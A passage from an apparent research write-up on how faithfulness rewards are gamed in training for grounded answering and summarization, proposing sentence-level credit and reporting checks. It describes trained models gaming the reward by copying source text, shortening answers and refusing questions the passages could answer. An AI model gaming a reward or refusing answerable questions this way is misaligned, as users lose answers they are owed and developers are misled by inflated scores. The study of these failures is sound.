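Before training, MiniCheck rejected 15.3% of Qwen's own sentences on ASQA and 4.2% of the copied ones, so $s_a=0.847$ and $s_c=0.958$. If a fifth of the sentences are copied, the reward is $0.847+0.2\times0.111=0.869$. If four fifths are copied, it is 0.936, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Human labels show a similar gap in an existing collection of answers, where people had marked errors in 12.2% of the models' own sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones.

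Copying can't explain the whole gain. At these rates, an answer made only of copied sentences would earn 0.958, but the trained model reached 0.989. The model must also have become more selective about what it included, which is easier in 14 words than in 74. Support for the few sentences it still wrote itself, as measured by a held-out version of MiniCheck, rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. Some of this may be real improvement, but a model that drops its riskier statements would produce the same figure.

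### Why penalties moved the problem elsewhere

A penalty on one shortcut leaves the reward for the others in place. The drift penalty, which holds the model close to its original behaviour, kept copying at its old level, but answers became shorter and refusals more than doubled. Making this penalty stronger would not help much. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

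$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. For any $\beta$, this favours whatever raises $R$, including copying and refusing. A larger $\beta$ only makes every change smaller, the useful ones included.

The copying penalty subtracted just enough from the reward to cancel the advantage of copied sentences. The model then mostly declined to answer. Refusals avoided the penalty because they copied nothing, and the high average reward suggests that MiniCheck accepted most of them. Across all models and datasets tested, nearly half of the refusals under this penalty were to questions the passages answered at least in part, according to an LLM judge.

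Preference training had a similar problem. Pham and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers with almost equal amounts of copying, so that the preferred answer differed only in how well the source supported it. Copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

### Rewarding single sentences

The alternative that Pham and colleagues propose gives credit to each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or if the checker accepts it from the question alone. Otherwise its credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

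$$\phi(p)=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

This is 0 at $p=0.5$, 0.58 at $p=0.75$ and 1 at $p=1$. Training then makes a sentence more probable only if its credit is above the average over all sentences in the eight answers.

How sentences are compared matters as much as how they are credited. Suppose two answers each have two supported sentences in the model's own words, but the first also has a copied sentence and the second an unsupported one. The ordinary rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training on whole answers promotes every sentence in the first, including the copied one, and suppresses every sentence in the second, including the two good ones. With sentence-level credit of 1 for each good sentence and 0 for the others, the four good sentences get a training weight of +0.71, and the copied and unsupported ones get −1.41.

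Pham and colleagues tested the method with four models on five datasets. At the median, an LLM judge found 38% fewer errors per sentence that the models wrote themselves rather than copied, and a held-out checker found 46% more supported sentences of this kind per answer. Copying, refusals and empty sentences fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average reward on the original measure was 90.6, compared with 92.7 for ordinary training with a drift penalty, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the worse model.

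Two human annotators, who did not know which model had written what, judged two sentences of Llama-3.1-8B's own for each of 250 questions, one from before training and one from after. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8% ($p=0.01$). The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, with the rest tied, a difference that could be due to chance ($p\approx0.12$, sign test). When the comparison was with a model given ordinary training with a drift penalty, they preferred the new model's answer in 28 pairs and the other's in 14 ($p\approx0.04$).

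The sentence ratings confirm an improvement for one model on one dataset. The annotators did not rate individual sentences from the ordinarily trained models in the same way, so we still depend on automatic judges for the claim that the new method makes a model's own sentences more reliable than ordinary training does. The copying test detects only identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own. The new method also makes models answer some questions they should have refused.

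These shortcuts could be weaker in summarization. A summarizer can rarely refuse, and an XSum summary is a single sentence, so adding sentences can't raise an average score. When Roit and colleagues used an entailment reward on XSum, summaries became shorter but copying hardly increased. Longer summaries, however, are more like the answers in this experiment, and any reward that averages over their sentences follows the same formula.

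### What to report beside a metric gain

A study that reports a higher source-based score should also report how much the summaries copy before and after optimisation. If copying rose, the fair comparison is with an ordinary summarizer adjusted to copy equally. The decoding constraint of Dreyer and colleagues allows this adjustment without retraining. Wan and colleagues at least reported the change in copying for their lookahead method, which makes its human-judged gain on XSum easier to interpret.

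Papers should report summary length and some measure of content alongside the metric score. A fall from 74 words to 14 is obvious, but a summarizer that leaves out one uncertain detail per summary could gain several points with little visible change.

The most direct check is support for the sentences that the model wrote itself, as a rate and as a number per summary. The rate alone can mislead, as these averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five datasets show:

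| Training | Own sentences without support | Supported own sentences per answer | Copying | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence-level credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

The model that refuses four questions in five has the lowest error rate of the four models, but also the fewest supported sentences. The count of supported sentences can still include empty ones, so a study should remove those before counting. Summarization has no question to test sentences against, but the article's headline might serve instead.

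Human evaluations can include the same checks with little extra work. If raters judge single sentences, a program can later separate the copied sentences from those the model wrote itself, and researchers can report faithfulness for each group.
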